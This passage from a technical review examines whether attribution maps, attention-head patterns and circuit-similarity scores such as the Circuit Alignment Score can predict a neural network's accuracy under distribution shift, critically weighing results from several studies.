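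| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

On the view task, ActDiff raised the AUROC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the IoU fell from 0.05 to 0.02. When the IoU was computed from input gradients, GradMask had the highest (0.17, compared with 0.10 for standard training), but its networks did no better than guessing. These IoUs are all so low that their differences may mean little, but a developer who used them to choose a training method would still have rejected ActDiff, which performed best.

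On the site task, masked training had the best AUROC with an IoU of only 0.38. Across the six methods, average IoU and average AUROC have a rank correlation of 0.67, but with so few methods, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that high roughly one time in ten. The correlation falls to 0.41 if the IoU comes from input gradients and to −0.09 if it comes from occlusion. When Viviano and colleagues plotted every network separately, they found no positive relationship on either X-ray task.

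The IoU was computed on the shifted test images, which a developer would not normally have before deployment. Even with this advantage, the IoU did not identify the networks that performed well on those images.

One of their comparisons supports the score. They also trained networks on versions of both tasks in which site or view had no link with disease. Under standard training, the AUROC was then 0.93 on the site task and 0.76 on the view task, and the IoUs were 0.42 and 0.10, higher than the 0.33 and 0.05 in the table. The IoUs from the other two attribution methods were also higher. So without the marks in training, networks that could learn a shortcut had lower IoUs on average. But the test images also differed between the versions, and an average over ten networks doesn't show that the IoU could pick out a single unreliable one.

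The relationship may have failed to hold partly because five of the six methods used the marks in training, and two of these directly penalised attribution outside the marked region. The experiment therefore mixes the score's ability to predict behaviour with the effects of training on something close to the score.

Viviano and colleagues also point out that their datasets were small, their shifts large and their real tasks all medical. A shortcut can also lie inside the marked region, where none of these measures would detect it. For example, a scanner's contrast affects the heart's pixels as much as those at the edge. A network trained only on marked regions can also respond to similar textures elsewhere, which lowers the IoU even if the network learned the right evidence. Viviano and colleagues came to doubt that attribution maps can diagnose poor generalisation, but they want tests in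 other settings before anyone concludes that there is no relationship. For text classifiers, *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) likewise found that increased plausibility did not predict improvements on out-of-distribution data.

### Attribution to a known shortcut

People can also mark what a model should not rely on. *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples* (Singhal, Forristal and colleagues, 2023) considers a developer who has several language models with similar accuracy on the training domain and has labelled ten examples from a new domain. The developer wants to know which of any two models will do better in the new domain.

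One task in the paper is to decide whether a first sentence implies a second. Models often learn to answer yes whenever the second appears word for word inside the first. This shortcut fails for "The judge heard the lawyer left", which does not imply "The judge heard the lawyer". If a model relies on the shortcut, the shared words should have high attributions. In one example, the total attribution on the shared words was 0.31, 0.25 and −0.04 for three models, and the models with less attribution there did better on new data.

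Singhal and colleagues drew 400 to 500 random samples of ten examples each and counted how often each score ranked a pair of models correctly, which guessing would do half the time. They compared scores designed for the known shortcut with general scores, such as the difference between the total attributions of the two sentences, and with the models' accuracy on the same examples. The attributions came from SHAP, which estimates a word's contribution by averaging its effect over many combinations of the other words.

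| New data | Accuracy on ten examples | Best score for the known shortcut | Other general scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases with swapped words | 88.7% | 91.4% | 56.6–74.3% |
| Second sentence is a run of words from the first | 90.6% | 91.3% | 50.4–69.2% |
| Second sentence is a clause of the first | 81.6% | 87.1% | 50.6–75.2% |

The best scores beat accuracy by 2.7, 0.7 and 5.5 percentage points. On three simpler synthetic tasks, the gains with LIME, another attribution method, were 0.4, 1.9 and 3.6 points. Attributions helped most when two models had similar accuracy. For one synthetic pair with accuracies of 95% and 98% on the full test data, accuracy on ten examples ranked the models correctly 58% of the time, while the attribution score ranked them correctly every time.

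The last column shows that a developer who didn't know the shortcut would have done much better to ignore the attributions and count correct answers. The choice of formula matters even for a developer who knows the shortcut, since a second score designed for the swapped words reached only 76.2%. Singhal and colleagues tried several scores and report the best results, but a developer with ten examples could not be sure of choosing the right score.

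The choice of models also made the task easier, because most were copies of one base model that had received different amounts of training on the new data. They therefore differed mainly in how much they still relied on the shortcut. When the models had different architectures, the scores mostly reflected the architecture. In the paraphrase task, one general score ranked two RoBERTa models below a DeBERTa model in every draw. This was correct for one RoBERTa model, which was slightly worse than the DeBERTa model (69.7% against 71.8%), but wrong for the other, which was much better (82.9%).

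### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A developer who knows about a shortcut can often remove it from the data or test for it directly, but a shortcut that nobody has thought of is harder to deal with. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using networks in which they had planted shortcuts. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of images in each of three datasets (hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs). To test whether a network relied on the shortcut, they added it to images of other classes and measured how often the network's answer changed to the class with the planted shortcut. They called a network spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time.

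They then compared attribution maps using structural similarity, which measures how alike two images look. Two random images score close to 0, and a score above 0.75 counts as high. When the image contained the tag and the network relied on it, the maps resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Integrated gradients scored 0.67 on the hand images and 0.79 on the dog images. Attributions can therefore confirm that a network relies on a visible shortcut once someone suspects it. None of the methods worked reliably for the blurred background.

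False alarms were common. Normal networks ignored the tag, but when they received images containing it, their maps still had a similarity to the same ideal map of 0.46 on the hands and 0.77 on the dogs. With plain gradients on the dog photographs, similarity was slightly higher for normal networks (0.76) than for the spurious networks, which had learned the shortcut (0.71). Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment suggests that this happens because attribution maps highlight whatever stands out.

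Adebayo and colleagues imitated an unknown shortcut by comparing the maps of spurious and normal networks on images without the shortcut. They concluded that the maps would not alert a developer, but their results support this less clearly than their text suggests. For three of the four methods, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak on their own scale, so the maps did differ. However, the maps of any two separately trained networks may differ this much, and the numbers are hard to interpret without that baseline.

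Their study of 200 users is easier to interpret. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. The median rating of the spurious network was 4 without explanations. It was 3 with attribution maps, whether or not participants had heard about possible shortcuts, so the maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the network. The only group to reject it, with a median of 2, knew about the possible shortcuts and saw explanations that measured how strongly a user-chosen concept affects the output, instead of maps.

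The maps may still contain the information even if people can't see it. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, criticised the similarity measures, showing that maps of pure noise scored 0.965 against an ideal map in a simple test. They replaced the human viewer with a classifier. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained the classifier to distinguish the maps of 70 networks from each group and tested it on the maps of the other 60.

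With integrated gradients, the classifier labelled 72% to 83% of the maps correctly on a dataset of simple flat shapes and at least 98.7% on a dataset of three-dimensional shapes. On the second dataset, it succeeded even with images that contained no shortcut and belonged to an unrelated class, where people could see nothing unusual.

This shows that a shortcut can leave traces throughout a network's attributions, but not that anyone could detect a shortcut they didn't already suspect. The classifier learned from 70 networks that had the shortcut being tested for and were trained in the same way as the test networks. A developer who could build such a collection would already know what to look for. Nobody has shown that a classifier trained on tags would recognise the effect of a different shortcut, such as a scanner's contrast.

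### Faithfulness after a shift

Agreement with marked evidence can show what a network relies on only if the attributions are faithful. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, found support for this in networks that answer questions about pictures. Individual answers were more accurate when their explanations were plausible and faithful, but not when they were plausible and unfaithful. Across whole networks, however, measures such as accuracy with only the marked objects visible did not predict out-of-distribution accuracy better than in-distribution accuracy did.

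Perhaps, then, developers should check faithfulness first and trust plausibility only where faithfulness is high. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, give reason to doubt that this would work after a shift. They measured faithfulness by deleting words. Let p(x) be the model's probability for its own answer given the full text, p(R) the probability given only the words with the highest attribution, and p(x∖R) the probability given only the remaining words. Sufficiency is high when the top words are enough for the answer, and comprehensiveness is high when the answer depends on them:

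Suff(R) = 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(R))

Comp(R) = max(0, p(x) − p(x∖R))

Because some models stay confident whatever they read, Chrysostomou and Aletras adjust both measures using the sufficiency of an empty text, Suff(0):

NormSuff = (Suff(R) − Suff(0)) / (1 − Suff(0)) and NormComp = Comp(R) / (1 − Suff(0))

Suppose the probability is 0.9 for the full text, 0.8 for the top words alone, 0.7 for the rest and 0.5 for an empty text. Then Suff(R) is 0.9, Suff(0) is 0.6 and Comp(R) is 0.2, so the normalised values are 0.75 and 0.5.

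Both measures of faithfulness often rose when a model trained on one set of reviews received another, although the researchers had expected them to fall. A model trained on short film reviews had an F1 score, a measure of accuracy, of 90.1 on similar reviews and 84.3 on longer ones from another site. Its comprehensiveness with the best attribution method, attention scaled by gradients, rose from 0.39 to 0.54. A developer who took higher faithfulness as a sign of reliability would have wrongly expected accuracy to rise.

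Some of these increases have nothing to do with the explanations. For a model trained on Yelp reviews, the sufficiency of randomly chosen words rose from 0.23 to 0.41 when the test data changed to short film reviews. Two of the five attribution methods, including integrated gradients, also scored 0.41 there, no better than random words. Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend reporting the difference between each method's score and that of random words. But this correction doesn't restore the link with accuracy. In the same example, the best method's lead over random words grew from 0.20 to 0.31 while the model's accuracy fell.

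### Grading explanations by performance after a shift

In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) use performance after a distribution shift to grade explanations, whereas the usual approach is to predict that performance from explanations. They assume that the features which cause an outcome keep predicting it when conditions change, so training a network to use those features should help it generalise.

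Their networks classify graphs, such as molecules with atoms as nodes. An explanation method selects the atoms it considers important, and a new network then trains with a right-reasons penalty on all the others. The Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) of the method is the relative gain in accuracy on out-of-distribution data:

EGS = 100% × (accuracy with the penalty − accuracy without it) / accuracy without it

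If the penalty raises accuracy from 60% to 66%, the score is 10%. Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 networks on two synthetic and two molecular datasets. They divided each dataset into four parts by a property such as molecular weight, trained on one part and tested on the others.

The first experiments used the true patterns in the synthetic graphs and the atoms that experts had marked in the molecules. With one type of network, all 32 scores in the main results were positive, from 0.01% to 10.58%. But each score is the highest of three results, one for each remaining part of the data, which exaggerates the gain. If the penalty had no effect and the three errors were independent, the highest would still be positive seven times out of eight. All 32 would rarely be positive by chance, so the marks probably helped. With another type of network, the expert marks lowered accuracy in two cases.

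Atoms selected by the eight explanation methods usually helped less than those the experts had marked, and gradient times input had a negative score in two of four molecular tests. In the synthetic graphs, many methods scored exactly zero because Zhang and colleagues reduced each method's output to its most common pattern, often a simple chain of three nodes. This chain occurs throughout the graphs, so every node counted as important and there was nothing to penalise.

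The EGS measures whether the selected features are useful for the task, not whether the original network used them. Suppose a network relies on the hospital's marker. A faithful explanation would select the marker, but a network trained to use only the marker would fail at a new hospital, so the explanation would get a low score. An unfaithful explanation that selected the heart would get a high score. A developer who chose the explanation method with the best EGS might therefore choose one that doesn't reveal the network's reliance on the marker.

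## Scores computed from attention patterns and circuits

Marked evidence can distinguish networks that rely on different parts of the input, but not networks that rely on the same parts and combine them differently. Suppose two networks check whether the brackets in a string are properly nested. One only checks that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones, while the other also checks that no bracket closes before it has opened. Both have to read every bracket, so nobody could mark a region that only the better network uses. Both accept "(())" and reject "(((", but only the counting network wrongly accepts "))((".

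Both networks can reach perfect accuracy if no string like "))((" occurs in the training or test data. They still compute their answers differently, and inspecting their internals might reveal the difference before a changed input does. Researchers have looked for it in the attention patterns of individual heads and in circuits.

### Bracket strings that fit two rules

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets, using training data that fit two rules equally well. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j brackets of a string of length n. The counting rule accepts the string if o(n) = c(n). The nesting rule also requires o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j. Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and the other half satisfied neither. The 1,000 out-of-distribution (OOD) test strings satisfied only the counting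 rule. Li and colleagues define OOD accuracy as the share of these strings that a network rejects, so a network that follows the nesting rule scores 100% and one that follows the counting rule scores 0%.

The networks had one to three layers, two or four heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. For each combination, Li and colleagues trained 15 networks with different starting weights and data orders. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on in-distribution strings. On the OOD strings, 66 networks scored 0% and 28 scored at least 90%. Changing only the starting weights or data order could move OOD accuracy by more than 90 percentage points, so a developer could not have told from the training setup which rule a network would learn.

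Another 18 networks, all with a single layer and no weight decay, classified the OOD strings by their first bracket alone. They can't have done this on in-distribution strings, because it would have misclassified about half of those that break both rules. Li and colleagues suspect that this behaviour is left over from early training and that the networks suppress it on familiar data. If so, a mechanism with no detectable effect in ordinary testing determined the networks' answers when the inputs changed, and a score computed on familiar inputs could easily miss it.

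To predict the rule, they looked at how much attention each head gives each bracket from the end of the string, where the network produces its answer. The bracket at position j is a violation if o(j) < c(j). In "()))((((", the balance o(j) − c(j) runs 1, 0, −1, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, so the third, fourth and fifth brackets are violations. Suppose a head gives each of these an attention weight of 0.20 and each of the other five 0.08. A threshold between the two values then separates the violations from the rest, so the head tracks violations on this string. A head also tracks violations if it gives every violation less attention than every other bracket. A head is hierarchical if it tracks violations on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of bracket.

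The resulting explanation score is yes or no, depending on whether the network has a hierarchical head on in-distribution data. None of the one-layer networks had such a head, and none learned to nest. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the OOD strings. However, 32% of the networks that rejected more than half did not have one.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the head adds anything to what a developer already knows. They fitted a predictor to the depth, width and weight decay of 150 randomly chosen networks and tested it on the other 120. Its AUROC for identifying networks that nest was 0.95, compared with 0.85 for the head, so the training settings were the better predictor for networks similar to those used in fitting. When they instead held out all the networks with one combination of depth and weight decay, the predictor's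 AUROC fell to 0.54, close to guessing, while the head's was still 0.73.

Defining a hierarchical head requires knowing the nesting rule in advance, and a developer worried about an unknown shortcut doesn't know the rule. A third predictor didn't need it, because it used 15 general attention statistics, such as the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. It did slightly better than the predictor based on hierarchical heads, with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.75, but it had to be trained on other networks whose OOD behaviour was already known.

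The second setting used 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model can produce this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where moving the first auxiliary gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" The models had the same architecture and training settings and differed essentially only in their random seeds, so differences in settings can't explain the result here.

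Li and colleagues checked 79 models for an attention head in the first three layers that puts more than 0.2 of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of in-distribution sentences. They found one in 59 models. Of these, 76% followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, and 85% of all models that followed the rule had the head. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models followed the rule, so predicting it for every model would have been right 67% of the time. Among the 20 models without the head, about 8 followed the rule. Models with the head were therefore more likely to follow the rule (76% against about 40%), which is useful information but a weak basis for approving a particular model.

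### Prediction without causal faithfulness

Li and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hierarchical head: violation-detecting heads, which always attend more to violations, and sign-matching heads, which do so only if the last bracket is itself a violation and otherwise attend more to the remaining brackets. Of the networks with a hierarchical head, 81% had only the sign-matching kind. The natural explanation for these predictions, that hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, is therefore wrong for most of the bracket networks.

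Li and colleagues then removed the patterns by forcing every head to spread its attention equally over all earlier positions. Networks with violation-detecting heads became worse at nesting on OOD strings, as expected, but networks with sign-matching heads became better. The sign-matching heads had therefore worked against the nesting rule, even though they predicted it as well as the violation-detecting heads did. Li and colleagues found the same contrast when they changed one head at a time or replaced the attention weights with their averages. In the language models, removing the predictive heads changed OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point on average.

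Fever is similarly a good sign of infection, even though it helps the body fight the infection. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may be a by-product of learning to nest, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They reject the idea that these heads are leftovers from early training, because weight decay tends to remove leftovers, yet the heads were more common with it.

Interventions on in-distribution data would not have revealed any of this. Equalising the attention lowered in-distribution accuracy by only 0.6% on average, and the effects in and out of distribution had a correlation of 0.24 across networks. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching in distribution also consistently favoured violations on the OOD strings. Seeing no effect from removing a head in distribution is therefore poor evidence that the head will not matter out of distribution.

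Li and colleagues argue that predicting behaviour on unseen inputs is a worthwhile aim in its own right. But the cause of a correlation matters once a developer uses it to change the network. Someone who trained for more sign-matching heads because they correlate with nesting would be adding heads that hinder it. Without knowing the cause, a developer also can't tell when the correlation will stop holding. The bracket and question tasks each had two known rules and a population of networks to compare, and Li and colleagues accept that real models may have neither.

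### The Circuit Alignment Score

The Circuit Alignment Score (CAS), from *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, compares whole circuits and does not require knowing the right rule. It assumes that a reliable network should use much the same circuit to recognise a dog in a photograph as in a painting, and a different one for a horse. Photographs and paintings are two domains, or sets of images that each come from one kind of source.

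The method starts from a network trained on ordinary photographs and freezes its weights. It adds small trainable modules, called adapters, at three or more points in the later layers, and trains only these and the final classifier on the source domains. It then finds a circuit for each class in each domain by switching off one unit at a time, an internal version of occlusion. For unit u and class k, the effect is

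Δᵤ(k) = average over images of class k of [ŷₖ(x) − ŷₖ(x with u set to 0)]

where ŷₖ is the network's output for class k. In each layer, the method keeps the K units with the largest effects, positive or negative. It switches these off again one by one, to measure how much each changes the kept units in the next layer, and ignores connections weaker than 0.0001. This leaves a small graph with a weight on each unit and connection.

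A graph kernel then measures how alike two of these graphs are, from 0 to 1. The default kernel counts the small tree-shaped patterns that the graphs share and scales the count so that a graph has a similarity of 1 with itself. For c classes and two domains, the results fill a matrix in which Sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the circuit for class i in one domain and the circuit for class j in the other. The score is the mean of the diagonal minus the mean of everything else:

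CAS = (1/c)·Σᵢ Sᵢᵢ − (1/(c(c − 1)))·Σᵢ≠ⱼ Sᵢⱼ

Here is an invented matrix for two classes.

| | Dog, paintings | Horse, paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, photographs | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Horse, photographs | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The diagonal has a mean of (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7 and the other two entries have a mean of 0.25, so the score is 0.45 on a scale from −1 to 1. The score would fall to 0.15 if the circuits for dogs and horses grew more alike and raised the off-diagonal mean to 0.55, or if the circuits for each class grew less alike between domains and lowered the diagonal mean to 0.4. The paper argues that a good measure must separate these two kinds of failure. They can be told apart in the matrix but not from the single score used to rank networks. With more than two source domains, that score is the average over all pairs of domains.

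### Results for 48 networks

*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* tests the score on 48 networks, made by combining four architectures, four training objectives and three kinds of regularisation. The images come from three collections. PACS has seven classes in four domains (photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches), Office-Home has 65 classes in four domains, and DomainNet has 345 classes in six. Each test holds out one domain, trains on the others and compares the networks' scores with their accuracy on the held-out domain.

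The table gives the average rank correlations. Source validation accuracy is accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. ALine-D estimates accuracy from how often several networks agree on unlabelled images from the new domain. CKA is a standard measure of similarity between internal representations.

| Predictor | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Alignment Score | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
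| Source validation accuracy | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| ALine-D | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Jacobian norm (size of input gradients) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Validation accuracy is the most important baseline because every developer already has it. CAS outperforms it by 0.14 to 0.17 on all three collections, which is the clearest advantage over ordinary testing that any explanation score has shown.

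The circuits also differ more between domains than random variation in extracting them would explain. On PACS, circuits from different random subsets of the same domain had an average dissimilarity of 0.10, compared with 0.50 for circuits from different domains. Between pairs of domains, the score ranges from 0.62 for paintings and photographs to 0.28 for photographs and sketches, in line with how different the images look.

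A developer could use the score to decide which candidates to test first. With cartoons as the held-out domain, the best of the 48 networks was among the top five by CAS, but only among the top seven by validation accuracy. Using CAS would save two tests, though each test would still require labelled cartoons. This result covers only one of 14 possible held-out domains, and cartoons had the highest correlation of the four domains in PACS. It also does not show whether the top network by CAS would beat the top network by validation accuracy. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026) found no consistent gain of this kind from measures computed on training data.

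### Source domains, settings and guarantees

CAS requires labelled images of every class from each source domain, as well as training the adapters, although the paper describes it as a prediction from the weights alone. It needs no images from the new domain. It also needs at least two source domains, because otherwise there are no circuits to compare across domains. With only one, the correlation fell to between 0.39 and 0.52, depending on the kernel and the collection. A hospital with only its own X-rays could therefore gain little from the score.

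Several source domains are not enough either if they contain the same shortcut. Suppose two hospitals train a network together and both put the same metal marker on patients in the cardiac ward. The circuit for an enlarged heart could respond to the marker at both hospitals and stay almost unchanged between them, which would give the network a high score. The network would still fail at a third hospital with different markers. The paper proves that a network with perfect accuracy in every domain must have circuits that are preserved across domains and distinct between classes. It does not follow that a network with such circuits has perfect accuracy in every domain, which is what a developer who relies on a high score needs to be true.

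The results also depend on K, the number of units kept per layer. For each collection, the paper reports results at the K that gave the highest correlation with OOD accuracy (30 for PACS, 60 for Office-Home and 164 for DomainNet). A developer without data from the new domain could not choose K this way. If the paper had used 30 units everywhere, the correlation would have been 0.78 on Office-Home and probably between 0.65 and 0.70 on DomainNet. Both are still higher than the correlations for validation accuracy, but on DomainNet the advantage shrinks by about half or more. With only five units, CAS did worse than validation accuracy on all three collections.

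The paper also offers a mathematical guarantee about the ranking. Take two networks whose scores differ by m on average over all possible domains, and let σ be the standard deviation of that difference from domain to domain. If the method samples M domains independently, the chance that it puts the two networks in the wrong order is at most

σ² / (M·m²)

With three domains and m and σ both 0.1, the limit is one in three. It shrinks as the number of domains grows, but PACS and Office-Home have only three source domains at a time, and DomainNet has five. These domains also were not drawn at random.

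More importantly, the wrong order here means an order that differs from the ranking by CAS over all domains, not from the ranking by accuracy. The paper links the two rankings by assuming that a network with higher OOD accuracy always has a higher average CAS, which is what a developer would want to establish. The guarantee is that more domains give a better estimate of the score. The evidence that the score predicts accuracy is still the correlation across 48 networks.

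The paper uses ten permutations to test whether this correlation could be due to chance. A permutation test shuffles the accuracies among the networks and counts how often the shuffled data give a correlation at least as high as the real one. With ten shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. More shuffles would almost certainly have given a much smaller p-value, since chance would hardly ever produce a correlation of 0.88 among 48 independent networks. But these networks share four architectures and four objectives, so they are not independent. Some property shared by the networks in each family is a more likely explanation than chance.

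Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. The six correlations listed for the separate domains of DomainNet average 0.76, not the reported 0.79. For paintings in PACS, the paper gives 0.86 in one place and 0.91 in another. According to a footnote, the true OOD accuracies come from the repository of DomainBed, a public test suite for this kind of generalisation, but the main text describes training and testing the networks directly. If the accuracies came from other networks with similar recipes, the correlation would be weaker evidence about the networks whose circuits the paper examined. These problems don't overturn the result, but they make an independent replication more important.

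### Training objectives and architectures

Plain training, which only minimises the average error, produced networks with low scores and low OOD accuracy. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) produced the highest values of both. It adds a penalty if rescaling the network's output would reduce the error in one of the source domains. The other two objectives, CORAL and DANN, fell in between. CORAL penalises statistical differences between the domains' internal features, and DANN trains the features so that a second network cannot tell which domain an image came from.

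This order is surprising because *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021), which introduced DomainBed, found that no specialised objective, IRM included, clearly beat carefully tuned plain training on average. Both results could be correct, since the circuit study froze most of each network and used the same settings for every run, and plain training may do relatively badly under those conditions. If so, the correlation may depend on conditions that developers would not normally choose.

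IRM, CORAL and DANN all push a network to treat the source domains alike, and CAS measures how similar the network's circuits are across those domains. CAS could therefore be higher for networks trained with these objectives, whether or not they generalise better. In a pool where plainly trained networks generalised as well as IRM networks, CAS would then rank them too low.

According to the paper, the correlation persists when either factor is fixed. The rank correlation was between 0.89 and 0.96 among networks with the same objective, and between 0.91 and 0.95 among networks with the same architecture, so neither factor alone can explain the whole result. However, each comparison covers only about 12 networks, and the other factor still varies within it. Fixing both factors leaves just three networks, which differ only in regularisation and are too few to test the correlation.

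Developers often have many runs of one training recipe and no obvious way to choose among them. Li and colleagues found with their bracket networks that such runs can behave in opposite ways. The CAS paper's analysis suggests that CAS would struggle here, because networks trained with the same objective have much closer scores and the method needs many more domains to rank them. The paper also doesn't compare CAS with a predictor that uses only the architecture and the objective. When Li and colleagues tried that sort of baseline on familiar settings, it did better than the attention head.

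### Circuits computed on the new data

*Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had earlier proposed two circuit scores for vision transformers, both of which use unlabelled images from the new conditions. Dependency Depth Bias (DDB) ranks candidate networks before deployment. The Circuit Shift Score (CSS) tracks one network after deployment by measuring how far its circuit on new images has moved from its circuit on familiar ones. The paper reports that both scores correlate with performance more strongly than existing methods do, by an average of 13.4% for DDB and 34.1% for CSS.

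One version of CSS is 1 minus the intersection over union (IoU) of the strongest connections in the two circuits. If each circuit has 100 strong connections and they share 60, the distance is 1 − 60/140, or about 0.57. To decide what distance should raise an alarm, Peng and colleagues apply artificial changes such as fog, noise and cartoon effects to familiar images and observe how well the network performs. The alarm is therefore less reliable the less these changes resemble real ones.

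*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* includes both scores in its comparison. DDB had a rank correlation of 0.89 on PACS, 0.79 on Office-Home and 0.63 on DomainNet, while CAS restricted to transformers had 0.91, 0.83 and 0.74. With only 12 transformers in the pool, the 0.02 gap on PACS is too small to be meaningful, but the 0.11 gap on DomainNet may be real. CSS had a higher correlation than CAS on PACS, at 0.98, but Peng and colleagues designed it to compare one network across conditions, not different networks.

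DDB was also little better than ordinary accuracy at ranking the networks in this collection. The supplement to *Inside-Out* gives results for all 12 ways of training on one PACS domain and testing on another. Averaged over these, in-distribution accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.88 with OOD accuracy, and the three versions of DDB have between 0.88 and 0.90. The best version has a more linear relationship with OOD accuracy, with an average R² of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for in-distribution accuracy, so it may be better at estimating how much networks differ in OOD accuracy.

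Accuracy probably ranked the candidates so well because they differed so much. Some had no pretraining, while others were pretrained on huge image collections. Average OOD accuracy on PACS ranged from 20% to about 70% across types of pretraining. Almost any measure that correlated with pretraining quality would have ranked them well. A harder test would use networks with nearly equal validation accuracy, like the bracket networks.

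All circuit scores also depend on how researchers extract the circuits. In the same supplement, Peng and colleagues compare six extraction methods by keeping only the connections each method selects and measuring how much the output differs from the full network's. On ImageNet photographs, this error was 0.10 for the best method and 0.59 for the worst, compared with 0.73 for randomly chosen connections. CAS can in principle use any extraction method, but the paper tests it with only one.

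### Measures of internal activity

Circuits may not be necessary for this kind of prediction. The CAS paper argues that measures such as CKA, which compare internal activity, are bound to fail because two networks can produce identical features just before the final classification using different circuits. The paper proves that such pairs exist but, as with the spread scores, does not show that they are common. The proof also does not cover measures that include the activity of earlier layers.

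Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), however, argue in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* that reverse-engineering circuits often gives no useful warning of failure. They propose using overall markers, much as doctors use biomarkers. In networks pretrained on ImageNet, they found that the geometry of the internal representations predicted performance on out-of-distribution data more reliably than in-distribution accuracy did. Nobody has compared these markers with CAS on the same networks, so it is unclear whether extracting circuits improves predictions enough to justify the extra work.

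### Circuit stability in language models

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, applies a related idea to language models. A model that has learned a general method for a task should use roughly the same circuit for all versions of it. Sun gives each connection e in the network an importance, equal to the average rise in the loss L when the connection is removed:

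c(e) = average of [L(without e) − L(full model)]

He computes these values separately for each subtask, such as adding numbers of a given length. The rank correlation between the values for two subtasks measures how similar their circuits are. The average correlation over pairs of subtasks measures the model's circuit stability.

Sun compared the circuits that Gemma-2-2b, a language model with two billion parameters, uses for 64 subtasks of addition, with one to eight digits in each number. The circuits formed about five groups. Sums with a longer first number mostly belonged to a different group from sums with a longer second number, although a + b equals b + a. The model's accuracy also depended on which number was longer, and swapping the two lengths sometimes changed it by more than 20%.

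Prompting can also change circuit stability. When Sun asked two larger models to reason step by step about whether statements on sports were plausible, their accuracy and circuit stability both rose. The result covers only two models and one task, so it does not show that the more stable circuits caused the better answers.

A high or low value is hard to interpret, as tests on logical expressions show. The small model phi-1.5 used significantly different circuits for expressions with and without brackets. In expressions containing only "not", brackets make no difference to the answer, but adding them lowered the model's performance by 40%. When the expressions also contained "and", the circuits again differed, but performance hardly changed. Sun explains that brackets can change the meaning of these expressions, so a good model should treat them differently. The same instability therefore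 accompanied a failure in the first case and sound behaviour in the second, and only someone who already knew the rules of logic could tell which to expect.

Sun examined each model on subtasks where he could also measure its accuracy directly, and did not rank a population of models by stability. The results connect circuits with where a model fails, but they do not yet show that a developer could use stability to predict failures on untested tasks.

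## What a test of predictive power must rule out

A correlation between an explanation score and OOD accuracy can arise even if the score gives a developer no useful information. The networks may come from a few families that differ in both quantities. The researchers may have adjusted the score after seeing the accuracies, or a measure that is easier to compute may predict them just as well. To rule out these possibilities, a test needs networks that differ in how they behave under changed conditions, and baselines that are easy to compute. The researchers must fix the score before they see the outcome and test it on networks and shifts they did not use to design it. The error bars must also reflect the number of networks, not the number of images each one classified.

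### Equal accuracy and different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, explain why ordinary accuracy does not determine OOD behaviour. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on new data from the training conditions. Arbitrary details such as the random seed then determine which one the developer gets.

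One study trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. It then tested the copies on ordinary photographs, artificially corrupted versions, and ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
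| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

If the accuracies follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 50 networks would typically differ by about 11 points on pixelated images and by half a point on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images did little to identify the networks that did better on corrupted ones, since every 95% confidence interval for the correlation between the two included zero. Accuracy on one kind of corruption was also a poor guide to accuracy on another. A score that predicts performance on pixelated images may therefore not predict it on low-contrast images, so a test needs more than one distribution shift.

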